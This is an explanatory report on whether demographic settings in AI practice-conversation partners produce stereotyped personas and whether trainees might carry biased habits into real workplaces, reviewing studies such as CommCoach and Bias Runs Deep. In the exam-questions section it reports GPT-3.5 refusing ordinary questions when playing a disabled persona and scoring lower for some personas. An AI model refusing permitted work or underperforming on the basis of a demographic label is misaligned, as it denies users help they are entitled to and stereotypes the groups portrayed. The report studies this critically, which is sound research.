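# Stereotypes in user-customised AI personas, and whether people learn biased ways of talking from simulated partners

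## What is a user-customised simulated partner, and why might it spread stereotypes?

A simulated partner is a character in a practice conversation whose lines come from a language model. A manager can rehearse a dismissal with a simulated employee, a medical student can take a history from a simulated patient, and a salesperson can try a pitch on a simulated buyer. In some products the partner is user-customised, which means the user can choose traits such as the partner's gender, age and education. This has raised the worry that the model will play the partner as a stereotype of the chosen group, and that the person practising, the trainee, will then apply that stereotype to people at work.

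A large language model is a program that produces text. Its developers feed it an enormous body of writing, from which it learns to predict which words are likely to come next, and then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in 2023, is a well-known older example. To make such a model play someone, a developer or a user gives it a written description. The character is the persona, and the description is the persona prompt. A prompt for a manager's practice session could read like this:

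> You are Denise, a 58-year-old woman. You left school at 16 and have worked in the company's warehouse for twenty years. Your manager has asked to see you because you were late three times this month. You are tired and a little defensive. Reply as Denise, one or two sentences at a time.

Denise's age, gender and education are demographic traits because they place her in a group, unlike her tiredness and defensiveness. The prompt also contains cues, meaning anything in the text that signals a demographic trait. The words "58-year-old woman" state her age and gender explicitly, but the name Denise or a single "she" would be enough to suggest a woman. Real descriptions can be sparser. A University of Rochester practice case for teachers describes Jordan, an 8-year-old pupil who has failed to hand in homework for the third time in a week, and refers to Jordan as "they".

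No persona prompt covers everything. Denise's leaves out how she feels about new software and whether she has grandchildren, but the model has to produce an answer if the manager asks. *Building Better AI Agents* (Sun, Zhan and Such, 2024) gives the example of a persona described as a 21-year-old physics student from Canada, who may prefer bowling in one conversation and skiing in the next, since both fit the description. The model fills such gaps with what its training makes likely. For an older warehouse worker, that depends on what people have written about older workers and warehouse workers, including the lazy and unkind parts. The model's answers could therefore stereotype these groups, which means portraying their members as more alike, or more different from other groups, than they are.

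Some tools add a coach agent, a second model that watches the practice conversation and advises the trainee. *AI-Powered Training Tools for Practicing Conversations*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a Skillsoft product that lets the university's staff practise workplace conversations with AI playing both the other person and a coach. Stereotypes can also enter through the coach's advice, which presents one way of talking to this particular partner as the right one.

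### Who chooses the traits

Demographic settings are common in current training products. PCS Simulator, for example, gives health care students simulated patients to interview, and a teacher can customise a patient by copying a ready-made one and editing it. In *Copying and Basics*, a page in the maker's help centre, Székely explains that the gender setting determines the patient's voice and that the patient's answers reflect the age and weight the teacher enters. The teacher can also choose the patient's accent in English.

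A longer written description covers the rest of the patient's life. In *The Ins and Outs of the Patient Concept*, Vigh gives the example of a middle-school teacher with a bachelor's degree, two children and a liking for tennis. If the instructor writing the case leaves out marriage, children, schooling or work, the AI makes them up, and the details can change from one session to the next. Vigh describes these inventions as "usually realistic and believable". Believable details help a lesson run smoothly, but they can also hide stereotypes, because people are less likely to question a detail that seems to fit a patient of a certain age and accent.

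Luster sells practice conversations for sales staff. According to its *How to Create and Manage Personas*, an administrator enters the simulated buyer's name, gender and age, then selects three personality traits, such as assertive, neurotic and skeptical for a difficult buyer. The guidance for choosing traits is "You know your buyers the best". An administrator who believes that older women make skeptical buyers can therefore write that belief into the persona before the model generates any dialogue. Second Nature, which also makes practice conversations, lets course creators choose a first name, a picture and a voice. Its *AI Persona Setup and Conversation Opening*, last updated in April 2026, describes the voices as configured by gender, age and accent.

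In all three products, a teacher, an administrator or a course creator sets the persona's traits before the trainee meets it. In other tools, the trainee does this. Ovida, which serves coaches, clinicians and financial advisers among others, asks trainees to describe the situation and the other person in their own words, then adds a random human name, according to its *Roleplay setup guide*. Learners on LinkedIn Learning, a large catalogue of online courses, can type in their own scenario, according to the University of Arizona's *How To Access AI Role Play*. The "user" in "user-customised" may therefore be the person who sets up the training or the trainee. An administrator's stereotype can reach every trainee who practises with that persona, whereas a trainee's description affects only that trainee but starts from what they already believe about the employee or patient.

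### The CommCoach study

Wilhelm, Ding and colleagues (2025) clearly state the worry about trainees in *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication*. The Virginia Tech team wanted to know how managers imagine AI could help them practise difficult conversations. They first showed mock-ups to five managers, who asked above all for realistic scenarios of their own and for immediate feedback. They then built a working tool, CommCoach, to give other managers something concrete to react to.

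CommCoach has two agents, both running on a January 2024 version of GPT-4. One plays an employee and the other acts as a coach. The trainee can start from a default scenario, in which a boss asks Taylor, an employee whose progress has been poor, to work through the weekend before a deadline. The trainee can also describe a situation from work, which the coach agent writes up as a scenario. The trainee then accepts the scenario or asks the coach agent to revise it.

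Each time the trainee sends a message, the software passes the conversation and the scenario to the coach agent, which returns true or false for whether to intervene. If the answer is false, the employee replies. If it is true, the coach agent writes feedback on the message, and a warning triangle appears beside the message. The trainee can discuss the feedback with the coach agent, or go back, reword the message and see how the conversation goes the second time.

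Apart from the scenario, the instructions for the simulated employee were only to keep replies short and colloquial, offer the trainee no advice, and "Sometimes have emotional fluctuations in your responses", without specifying which emotions or when. CommCoach had no setting for age, gender or education. To reduce gender bias, the software replaced names with placeholders before sending any text to GPT-4.

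Seventeen managers, 11 men and 6 women aged 20 to 65, were interviewed over Zoom. They worked in fields that included the military, health care, engineering and sales, and supervised from 2 to 84 people. Most came to the study by word of mouth. They talked about their earlier training, used CommCoach for about 20 minutes while thinking aloud, and then reflected on it. They valued having a private place to make mistakes, and most preferred to hear about a mistake immediately. One compared the practice to strength training, a way for newer leaders to "get some reps and sets in".

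Eight of the 17 also wanted to adjust how the simulated employee behaved, mostly to make it harder to deal with. One asked for a "recalcitrant" or "reserved" character, and another for a "confrontational" one, to learn how to deflect the situation. A 20-year-old who supervised maths tutors suggested a menu of ready-made personality traits. The most relevant request here came from a 29-year-old manager with a military background, who recommended adding demographic details such as age or educational background. Wilhelm and colleagues later write that "some participants" wanted such details, but he is the only one they identify in their results.

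Wilhelm and colleagues observe that some managers used clearly gendered names when they created scenarios. Six of the 15 scenarios printed in an appendix give some cue to the employee's gender. Three of the employees are called Sharla, Bob and Tim. A fourth, Morgan, has a name that suits either sex, but the text mentions "her child". The other eleven are all called Taylor, the name CommCoach supplied when a manager gave none, and two of these Taylors are referred to as "he".

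The cues are sometimes part of the story. Morgan keeps leaving early to fetch her child from daycare, while Bob faces dismissal over his work and his attitude. Six scenarios are far too few to show how managers imagine women and men, and the pronouns may have come from GPT-4 rather than the managers, since it wrote up the scenarios from their requests. Either way, the simulations included gender even though the tool had no setting for it.

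### The warning and its support

Wilhelm and colleagues therefore warn that if designers let people customise personas in more detail, the agents may reflect the model's biases about demographic groups and may also "train their users to communicate with groups based on these biases".

To support the claim about the model, they cite research on how language models interpret what people write. They report that models label African-American vernacular English as toxic or abusive more often than standard American English, and often classify women's speech as more emotional. This evidence is somewhat indirect, because interpreting a group's speech is a different task from playing a member of that group, but other researchers have measured stereotyped output from personas themselves.

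The claim about the user has much less evidence behind it. The CommCoach study cannot support it, because Wilhelm and colleagues did not measure learning. They did not compare how the managers wrote to Sharla and to Bob, and did not follow anyone back to work. They acknowledge that their design allows no conclusion about effects on communication skills, and they ask for long-term studies of whether such tools change behaviour at all. Their only support for the claim is a citation of the paper by Sun, Zhan and Such.

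That paper is a "provocation", a short piece meant to start a discussion, and contains no experiment. It is mostly about the uses of personas and the difficulty of keeping them consistent. In one brief paragraph on ethics, Sun and colleagues list deception and the reinforcement of societal stereotypes as potential harms, and refer readers to a 2021 provocation by Alisha Pradhan and Amanda Lazar for a fuller discussion. The paragraph does not describe how a user would pick up a stereotype from a persona, or propose a way to find out. The citation is therefore evidence that other researchers share the concern, but not that anyone has seen the effect.

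Still, the idea is not far-fetched, because training is meant to change how people behave outside the training room. Sun and colleagues argue that teaching assistants who practise on simulated students will make fewer mistakes with real ones. If good habits can carry over from simulation to real life, bad ones presumably can too. But this argument assumes that good habits do carry over, which the CommCoach study did not measure either, and one of the managers doubted it. He thought the tool could teach someone how to plan a talk, but that to get better at giving it "you have to stand up and look someone in the eye".

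Even if practice worked well, it would not necessarily teach stereotypes. A manager can learn from Denise to state a problem clearly and early without learning anything about women of 58. To learn a stereotype, the manager has to connect Denise's behaviour with her age and sex, and then apply that connection to someone else.

### Five links from a setting to a real person

Spelled out, the feared harm needs five things to happen in order. Denise can serve as the example again.

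1. The user picks a trait. An administrator, or the manager who will do the practising, makes Denise 58 years old.
2. The model plays the trait stereotypically. Denise is baffled by the new scheduling app, and so is nearly every other older worker the model plays.
3. The trainee responds to the label and the behaviour. The manager explains the app slowly, twice, and drops the plan to put Denise in charge of it.
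4. The response becomes a habit. After enough sessions the manager talks this way to any older partner without thinking about it.
5. The habit reaches real people. An employee of 58, who may know the app better than the manager does, gets the slow explanation.

The last link is carry-over, a change in how someone treats real people that results from dealing with an AI. If any link fails, the harm doesn't happen in this way. For example, the model may play older workers with as much variety as younger ones. The manager may blame Denise's confusion on a badly designed app, practise once and forget about it, or drop the habit the first time a real colleague looks insulted. The CommCoach study provides evidence only about the first link. It shows that at least one manager wanted to set demographic traits, and that gender can appear without a setting for it.

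Even with a fairer model, the same harm could arise in other ways. If a manager reads that Denise is 58 and slows down before she has produced a single line, the manager already held the stereotype. An administrator can also type the caricature into the persona prompt, and the model then only has to follow instructions.

The links are also matters of degree. Suppose a stereotyped persona shifts the way a trainee talks during practice, half of that shift becomes a habit, and half of the habit carries over into conversations with real people. Those conversations would then show a quarter of the original shift. These fractions are invented, but they show why a large bias in a model's output need not have a large effect on employees. A small effect could still add up if a company has all its managers practise with the same Denise persona.

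Users sometimes base a persona on a real person they are about to speak to. Second Nature suggests that people preparing for a real call match the persona's name, role and organisation to that call, and one of the CommCoach managers wanted a reminder to review a scenario just before speaking to the person concerned. Someone who practises like this will soon meet that person, with the rehearsed lines still fresh. They have little time to forget a bad habit, but the real person also has an early chance to show them where the persona was wrong.

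## How does a demographic label change what a language model says?

If an administrator changes Denise's age from 58 to 38 in her persona prompt but keeps her job, lateness and mood the same, the model will probably write different lines for her. Some of the change makes sense, since a woman of 38 is less likely to mention retirement. The rest may come from stereotypes about older women. Research on how such labels change a model's output is relevant to the second link of the chain, in which the model plays a trait stereotypically. Most of it uses questionnaires, self-descriptions and exam questions instead of practice conversations, and it doesn't measure how trainees respond.

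### Why one label has so much influence

A language model predicts each next word from all the text so far, including the persona prompt. After "You are Denise, a 58-year-old woman", words that followed similar descriptions in the training text become more likely. If the manager asks about the new scheduling app, "my daughter had to show me" becomes more likely and "I found a shortcut for that" less likely. The stereotype that older women struggle with apps can therefore appear without anyone writing a rule for it. Later training probably adds to the effect because it rewards the model for following instructions, and here the instruction is to play a 58-year-old woman convincingly.

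The text that mentions a group also differs from the text its members write. A woman of 58 who emails a colleague about a broken app seldom mentions her age or sex. The phrase "older workers" appears more in management advice, news reports and jokes, often by people who are not older workers. The label therefore steers the model towards what outsiders have written about the group. The training text probably includes plenty of writing by 58-year-old women too, but most of it isn't labelled as theirs, so the label "58-year-old woman" does little to make the model imitate it.

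This explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because researchers rarely trace a line of output back to the documents that made it likely. However, they can test whether the output changes with the label. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested eleven open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them. They gave each model a real American's demographic profile and eight of that person's survey answers, and had it predict the person's answer to another question. Then they shuffled the profiles, so that each set of real answers came with another person's age, income and religion.

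In the real survey, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks, bonds or funds outside a retirement account than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. After the shuffle, the median model produced a gap of 51 points between respondents labelled with those two incomes. When the researchers sorted the same predictions by people's true incomes, the gap was 2 points. A simple statistical model, fitted to other people's answers in the same survey, also followed the shuffled labels, but it made more use of each person's actual answers.

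This suggests that individual details in a simulated partner's persona prompt may not outweigh the label. Denise's prompt could mention that she trained her colleagues on the last three scheduling systems, and the model might still portray her as helpless with the new one. That would be a more extreme failure than the one in the survey, though, because a direct statement about Denise's skills is much stronger evidence than eight opinions on economic policy are about someone's investments.

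### Real differences and exaggerated ones

Personas can differ without being stereotyped, because real groups differ on average in health, income and opinions. A model that gave every persona the same traits would also be wrong. A real difference becomes a stereotype when the model exaggerates it.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Workers in their thirties average 52 points on a test of office software, and workers in their fifties average 50. Within each group the standard deviation, a measure of how far people's scores spread around the average, is 10 points. The gap between the groups is therefore 0.2 standard deviations, or d = 0.2. If a manager picks one worker at random from each group, how often does the younger one score higher? Provided that both sets of scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, with equal spread, the probability is

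P = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. The √2 is there because the manager is comparing two people, and the difference between two independent scores varies √2 times as much as a single score. With d = 0.2, P is 56%, so the manager would do little better than a coin toss by betting on the younger worker.

A model that plays workers of both ages can exaggerate the gap between the two groups or shrink it until they look the same. It can also keep the averages right but reduce the variety within each group, which is called flattening.

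| Workers | Gap between averages | Standard deviation within each group | How often the younger worker scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2 points | 10 points | 56% |
| Simulated, exaggerated gap | 15 points | 10 points | 86% |
| Simulated, half the variety | 2 points | 5 points | 61% |
| Simulated, both distortions | 15 points | 5 points | 98% |
| Simulated, gap cut to a fifth | 0.4 points | 10 points | 51% |

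The loss of variety does more harm at the extremes than the rise from 56% to 61% suggests, and an auditor who checked only the averages would miss it. About one in six of the real older workers scores above 60, compared with about one in forty-four of the flattened personas. A manager could therefore practise with these personas for months without meeting an older worker who is excellent with software.

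Researchers need data on real people to tell an exaggerated gap from an accurate one. Many studies compare personas only with other personas, so they can show that a label changes the output, but not whether the change is too large, too small or about right.

### Marked words, caricature and flattening

Researchers often measure the effect of a label by having many personas describe themselves and looking for words that are much more frequent under that label than under a comparison label, such as "White" or "man". They call these marked words. Suppose 40 of 100 Black personas mentioned their resilience and only 5 of 100 White personas did. "Resilience" would then be a marked word for the Black personas. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models tend to describe Black personas in terms of resilience and strength. A filter that looks for insults will miss stereotypes like these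 because they are compliments.

A persona is a caricature when traits associated with the group crowd out everything else about the person. In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe Liv, one of the AI profiles that Meta launched on its social networks in 2023. Her description was "proud Black queer momma of two", and her posts and chats covered Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and her mother's collard greens and fried chicken. Any one of these details could be true of a real woman, but Liv was a caricature because nearly all of them came from her demographic label. Meta shut the profiles down after they drew wide attention in 2025.

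Researchers can measure caricature by comparing a persona's answers with those of a persona that has no label, and checking how much of the difference is material typical of the group. Caricature is clearest when the label has nothing to do with the task. For example, *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found greetings such as "Hola" and "Namaste" in code from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B when the prompt included a nationality.

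A test for flattening compares how much answers vary among real people and among the personas. If real 58-year-olds give a new app anything from one to five stars and the personas all give it two, the personas are flattened, regardless of the averages. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation that has run its own trials, summarises many studies as showing that AI survey answers tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

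A Penn State team compared AI personas with real people, according to the university's *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report*. The team gave models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 personas with a stated age, gender, race, occupation, nationality and relationship status. They put questions such as "What skills do you excel at?" to more than 1,500 of these personas and to 141 people with similar characteristics. A persona of a 50-year-old African American woman talked about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. A real person might mention one or two of these, but the people in the study talked more about work, parenting, volunteering and their health.

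The team sorted what they saw into four kinds of harm:

- Stereotyping relies on generalisations and stock ideas about a racial or cultural group.
- Exoticism presents a minority identity as foreign or unusual to make the story more interesting.
- Erasure leaves out the complicated histories and individual traits that make up a real identity.
- Benevolent bias uses polite or positive language that gets past filters for biased text.

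Stereotyping, erasure and praise overlap in a persona whose only trait is resilience. Comparing personas with real people makes this study more informative than a simple word count. But a sample of 141 people can't include many 50-year-old African American women, so the study is better evidence for the general pattern than for any one group. Its models date from 2024.

People practising a conversation may notice caricature more easily than flattening. If a persona brings up gospel music in a meeting about late invoices, a trainee may well realise that something is wrong. Flattening is visible only across many personas, so a trainee who meets three or four is unlikely to notice it.

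### Abstract wording

Stereotypes can also show in how a sentence is built. "She clicked the wrong button" describes an event, while "she is hopeless with computers" attributes the mistake to a lasting trait. Psychologists have found that people tend to use more abstract language when someone behaves as a stereotype predicts, and more concrete language when someone doesn't. They call this the linguistic expectancy bias.

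Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025), in *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, tested whether language models do the same, and whether playing a persona makes it worse. They collected 710 pairs of a group and an attribute, such as "German" and "always on time", from a Reddit discussion in which people named stereotypes that were true of themselves. Six open-weight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families then wrote short texts about a person who fitted the stereotype, a person who did not (a German who is not always on time), and a person with a random attribute (a German who hates mice). Each model wrote as an ordinary assistant and as 11 personas, including a socialist, a conservative, a Baby Boomer and a member of Generation Z.

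The researchers used three measures of abstraction:

- Concreteness is the average rating of the words on a scale from 1, very abstract, to 5, something people can perceive directly.
- Specificity is how precise the nouns and adjectives are, so that "spaniel" counts as more specific than "animal".
- Negation is how often words such as "not" appear, because people use them more when someone defies a stereotype.

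The models did not show the human bias, which would have made texts about stereotypical pairs, such as punctual Germans, the most abstract. The largest Qwen model, writing as an assistant, scored 2.99 for concreteness on stereotypical pairs, 2.93 on reversed ones and 2.96 on random ones. Personas hardly changed this. On stereotypical pairs, the same model averaged 2.95 as the political personas and 2.98 as the generational ones. Some of the differences were statistically significant, including the one between stereotypical and reversed pairs in this model, but they were all small.

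Sommerauer and colleagues still conclude that all the texts are abstract enough to convey stereotypes. The evidence doesn't support this well, because the texts about a German who hates mice were just as abstract, and hating mice isn't a stereotype of Germans. A simpler explanation is that these models write in a generic style about everyone. The result mainly shows that a persona label doesn't change every measure. None of the 11 personas had a gender, ethnicity or disability label, so the study didn't test the effects of those labels.

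### Lower scores on exam questions

A label can also change how accurately a model answers. *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study of this effect, tested four models with 19 personas, including a physically disabled person, a religious person, an Asian person and a Trump supporter. Using these personas, the models answered questions from 24 datasets covering mathematics, programming, medicine, law, ethics and other subjects. The researchers used three versions of the persona prompt and ran each three times to reduce the effect of chance and wording. They used scores for the persona "a human" as the baseline.

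A language model has no good reason to score lower on an exam when it plays a religious or disabled person, though it should fail a chemistry exam when it plays an eight-year-old. In GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, the physically disabled persona scored on average 33% lower than the able-bodied one, with a significant drop on 23 of the 24 datasets. The religious persona's score in college chemistry was 69% below the human baseline. But the man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant drop overall, and the African persona had one on only four datasets.

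Many of the errors were refusals. The disabled persona declined a law question, saying a disabled person couldn't physically do legal research. Such refusals made up 58% of that persona's errors. But two personas could also score differently on questions both attempted. On college mathematics, the Trump supporter scored 39% lower than the Obama supporter even with refusals excluded. These errors are harder to spot because the answers don't mention the persona.

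When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 directly whether disabled people are worse at mathematics, it answered no. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) found a similar split in GPT-4. The model produced few stereotypes when asked for a country's cultural norms, but when asked whether people from that country would agree with a stereotype, it predicted that they would. A developer who checks a simulated partner by asking the model about older workers could therefore get an unbiased answer and still end up with a stereotyped partner.

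The researchers also tried to fix the problem by telling GPT-3.5 not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, or to treat the persona as being as competent as any human. These instructions had little or no effect, and the last one widened the gap between the atheist and religious personas. Adding expertise to the persona did help, for instance by making it "a physically disabled historian" for history questions. A workplace tool could do this when the job is known in advance, but an open conversation may move on to unplanned subjects.

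The prompts may have made the bias look larger than it would be in ordinary use. One included the instruction that answers "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which encourages the model to guess what a religious person knows about chemistry. But persona prompts for simulated partners include similar instructions to be realistic. A simulated employee with a disability might decline to go through the budget figures, and the trainee would have no obvious reason to blame the model.

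The four models also differed in how many personas led to a significant drop on at least one dataset. The share was 42% for GPT-4-Turbo and 80% for both Llama 2 and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. It rose to 100% for the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so newer versions were not always less affected.

*Persona Non Grata* (Guerra-Solano and Li, 2026) tested 41 personas on small Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models under 48 combinations of persona wording, question wording and randomness. The personas with the best and worst scores changed with these settings. Larger models were steadier. Accuracy differed between two randomly chosen settings by an average of 6.6 percentage points in the smallest Qwen model and 1.6 in the largest. A ranking of personas from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model treats those groups in general.

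### When the model supplies the demographics

A model can also infer a demographic group from a trait. If the persona prompt gives a personality but leaves out gender or ethnicity, the model may fill in a group that it associates with that personality.

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, studied this with a 24-question personality test. They gave five models 826 sets of yes-or-no answers, which GPT-4o had generated in an earlier study, and asked them to describe the person behind each set, including gender, race, sexual orientation, religion and politics. They then altered the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait that has more to do with aggression and antisocial behaviour than with psychosis.

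The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links high psychoticism with being non-binary or LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models are treating these groups as disordered. The models may have been applying a different stereotype, one broader than hostility. The share of GPT-4o's personas with progressive politics also rose, from 35% to 98%, and creative jobs became more common in most models.

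Non-binary personas stayed below 1% in the other three models, GPT-3.5 and the two Llama models. In the larger Llama model, the share of male personas rose instead, from 78% to 94%. All five models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not hold for current models.

The highest possible score for neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and low mood, had a milder effect. The share of women among Claude's personas rose from 88% to 98%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at 91%. Real women score somewhat higher on neuroticism on average, so Claude's shift was in the right direction, but making 98% of anxious people female clearly exaggerates the group difference.

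A job title can have a similar effect. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared AI-generated workers in 41 occupations with real employment data and found exaggerated gender gaps. Occupations with mostly women tended to have an even higher share of women among the generated workers, while Black workers were nearly absent from most generated occupations and concentrated in a few stereotyped ones.

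This matters for tools without demographic settings. If a user gives the model only the word "confrontational", as one CommCoach manager wanted, the model may also choose the employee's gender or background. The trainee will then see the difficult behaviour paired with that group.

### Have newer models improved?

Demographic labels still affect what models released since late 2025 say, but the effects have changed. Some racial stereotypes are weaker in some models, while stereotypes about class and gender remain. In surveys, many differences between groups are now too small or even reversed.

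In their study of AI companions, Wang, Shi and colleagues had three models fill in one psychological questionnaire on aggression and another on submissive behaviour. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and two open-weight models, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B. Each persona prompt stated only race, gender, income and age. The table gives the differences in aggression score, on a scale from 29 to 145. Figures in brackets are too small to tell apart from zero.

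| Persona, and what it is compared with | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black man, with White man | (+1.1) | +21.3 | +7.7 |
| Hispanic man, with White man | (−0.2) | +24.6 | +9.5 |
| Indigenous man, with White man | (+3.0) | +32.5 | +10.3 |
| Asian man, with White man | −10.3 | +9.2 | (+1.5) |
| White woman, with White man | −12.2 | −3.3 | −7.4 |
| Lower income, with middle income | +13.3 | +13.0 | +7.8 |
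| Aged 65 or over, with 20 to 24 | −20.5 | −12.5 | −4.8 |

GPT-5-nano did not portray Black, Hispanic or Indigenous men as more aggressive than White men, but it did portray poorer people as more aggressive than people on middle incomes. To explain this, the researchers suggest that OpenAI may have trained the model against racial stereotypes but not those about class and gender, although they could not see how it was trained. One racial stereotype appeared in all three models, which portrayed Asian men as more submissive than White men by 5 to 12 points on a scale from 16 to 80.

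The study compared personas only with each other rather than with real people, so it can't show which of these gaps are exaggerated. Real men also tend to report more aggression than real women. Ministral's large racial gaps came mostly from unusually low scores for its White persona, while its scores for Black and Hispanic personas were close to those of the other two models. Questionnaire answers also may not match how a persona talks in conversation, since one that agrees with "I can't help getting into arguments" may still be polite to a manager.

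The survey study by Wang, Shan and Ku compares models' answers with those of real people. Its open-weight models included the recent Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 as well as older ones. Even when given each respondent's correct profile, the median model produced group differences only about a fifth as large as the real ones. For example, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to think that reducing inequality need not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within 5 points of each other. The models also reversed some differences. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government is not responsible for people's retirement income, but seven models showed the opposite pattern. The study also tested GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 on one of its two surveys. The best models on that survey reproduced about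 60% of the real differences, compared with 82% for the statistical model.

In the same survey, the median model reproduced 76% of the group differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in their opinions. If the same holds for simulated partners, Denise's money worries may be about right for her age and education, while her views on managers and fair treatment may not be. Her views probably matter more in a practice conversation about lateness.

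*How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite from Pew Research Center's own trial, in which AI respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers nearly universal. The errors were especially large for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults, according to the report's overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*. The studies may conflict partly because they measured different things. Wang, Shan and Ku measured differences only where the real groups were at least 5 points apart, so their figure leaves out any gap a model produced between groups that actually agree. Both kinds of error can exist in one model, so a developer who has ruled out exaggeration on one topic can't assume it is absent on another.

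Different models can also attach different stereotypes to the same label. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave GPT-5.1 and Gemini the same Democratic and Republican personas and the same briefing material. GPT-5.1's answers ran in the opposite direction from real people's on questions about the other party, which the researchers interpret as a stereotype of hostility to opponents. Gemini's did so on questions about the persona's own party, which they interpret as a stereotype of loyalty to one's own side. Party is not a demographic trait as this report uses the term, but the finding suggests that companies should recheck their personas if they switch their training tool to another model.

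Newer models still use stereotypes to fill in missing information. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tested how twelve models infer a user's profile, which is a different task from playing a persona. For users who fitted a stereotype, 44.8% of the inferences had no support in the evidence, compared with 37.0% for users who defied one. The difference appeared in all twelve models. It was 8.7 percentage points in GPT-5.5 and 4.7 in the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini, even though GPT-5.5 made fewer unsupported inferences overall.

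The evidence on exam questions is older. Gupta and colleagues found large drops in models from 2023, and results from the small models in *Persona Non Grata* don't show how the leading models of 2026 would perform. The leading models are far better at mathematics and science, but that alone doesn't show that they would now score as well with a disabled persona as with an able-bodied one. GPT-3.5 could also answer many of the questions that it got wrong when the prompt told it to be disabled.

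## Which stereotypes turn up in simulated patients, students and coaching feedback?

An exam score is a poor guide to how a simulated patient will talk or what it will talk about, so researchers have also studied the patients, employees and students that models play, and the feedback that models give to learners. The studies of simulated partners again address the second link of the chain, stereotyped portrayal. The studies of feedback address a route that bypasses this link, because a coach agent can pass on a stereotype even when the simulated partner shows none.

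### Who appears when nobody sets a trait

A teacher who is short of time may ask a model for a patient without giving any demographic details. *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts* (Veenhuizen and O’Malley, 2025) examined what patients models produce in response to such requests. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and a small 2024 model they call GPT-4-mini each generate 250 British patients, without asking for any particular age, sex or ethnicity. The models supplied the ages, and the researchers inferred sex from first names. They compared the results with the 2021 census of England and Wales.

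| Patients | Census | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 25 to 34 | 14% | 9% | 24% |
| 35 to 49 | 19% | 91% | 74% |
| 50 to 64 | 19% | 0% | 2% |
| 65 and over | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| Male | 49% | 65% | 93% |

The oldest patient was 47 in GPT-3.5's group and 56 in GPT-4-mini's. Because older people see doctors more often than younger ones, real patients would differ in age from these groups even more than the census population does. Of GPT-4-mini's 250 patients, 186 had the first name John and 211 had the surname Smith. When the researchers had an image generator draw the 18 most common patients, none of the portraits showed obesity, tattoos or piercings.

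The result for ethnicity is less certain. The researchers used software that estimates ethnicity from names, using census records. It classed 74.4% of GPT-3.5's patients as White British, exactly the census share, and none as Black or Asian, although these groups make up 12.7% of the population. But a persona called John Smith has no ethnicity beyond what the name suggests, and many Black Caribbean people in Britain have similar names. The software couldn't produce an estimate for GPT-4-mini because that model used only nine different full names.

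Both models are old, and newer ones may vary their patients more. If they don't, a medical student may never meet a simulated teenager or 80-year-old woman. This is also an argument for demographic settings, since teachers would need them to get such patients.

Some groups can also appear too often, particularly when a case is about a specific disease. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviews 72 studies of teaching cases written by models. It reports that large-scale analyses found cases that departed from the real prevalence of diseases and often overrepresented stereotyped groups. This is compatible with the surplus of John Smiths. When a prompt gives no other details, a model probably produces its most typical patient, whereas a diagnosis leads it to choose a group it associates with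 the disease. If a disease is somewhat more common in one ethnic group, the model may give it to that group nearly every time.

The review also covers stereotyped pairings of personal traits with occupations, and names that did not fit the patient's stated ethnic background. Scenarios about older patients rarely included LGBTQ or Indigenous people, or the social conditions that affect health. But the evidence is limited. Only eight of the 62 studies that evaluated their cases assessed bias. Forty of the 72 studies used models from the GPT-4 family, and only two used GPT-5 models.

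These were written cases and exam questions rather than live conversations. But a written case can easily become a persona prompt, and any stereotype in it then passes into the conversation. Teachers and students may not notice, since people in several of the reviewed studies had difficulty telling model-written cases from human-written ones when they did not know the source.

### How a partner with a stated trait talks

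Demographic settings can also control how a simulated partner speaks. *Digital Standardized Patients* (Jia and Qi, 2026) describes a prototype for Chinese medical schools in which the prompt includes the patient's educational background, which constrains their speech style and use of medical terms. Done well, this would give students practice at explaining a diagnosis without jargon, though a poor version would make everyone who left school early sound slow.

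Lee, Chang and Yang (2025), in *Enhancing Patient-Physician Communication*, tested whether GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 could play patients who speak African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar. They removed the patients' ethnicity from six sample cases from the American medical licensing exam. They asked each simulated patient six routine questions, such as "What allergies do you have?", and counted the dialect features and other informal forms in the answers. The table shows the average number per answer under four versions of the prompt.

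| Added to the medical case | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| An instruction to talk the way many African Americans do | 8.3 | 11.5 |
| A list of 37 dialect features | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Both | 9.8 | 16.1 |

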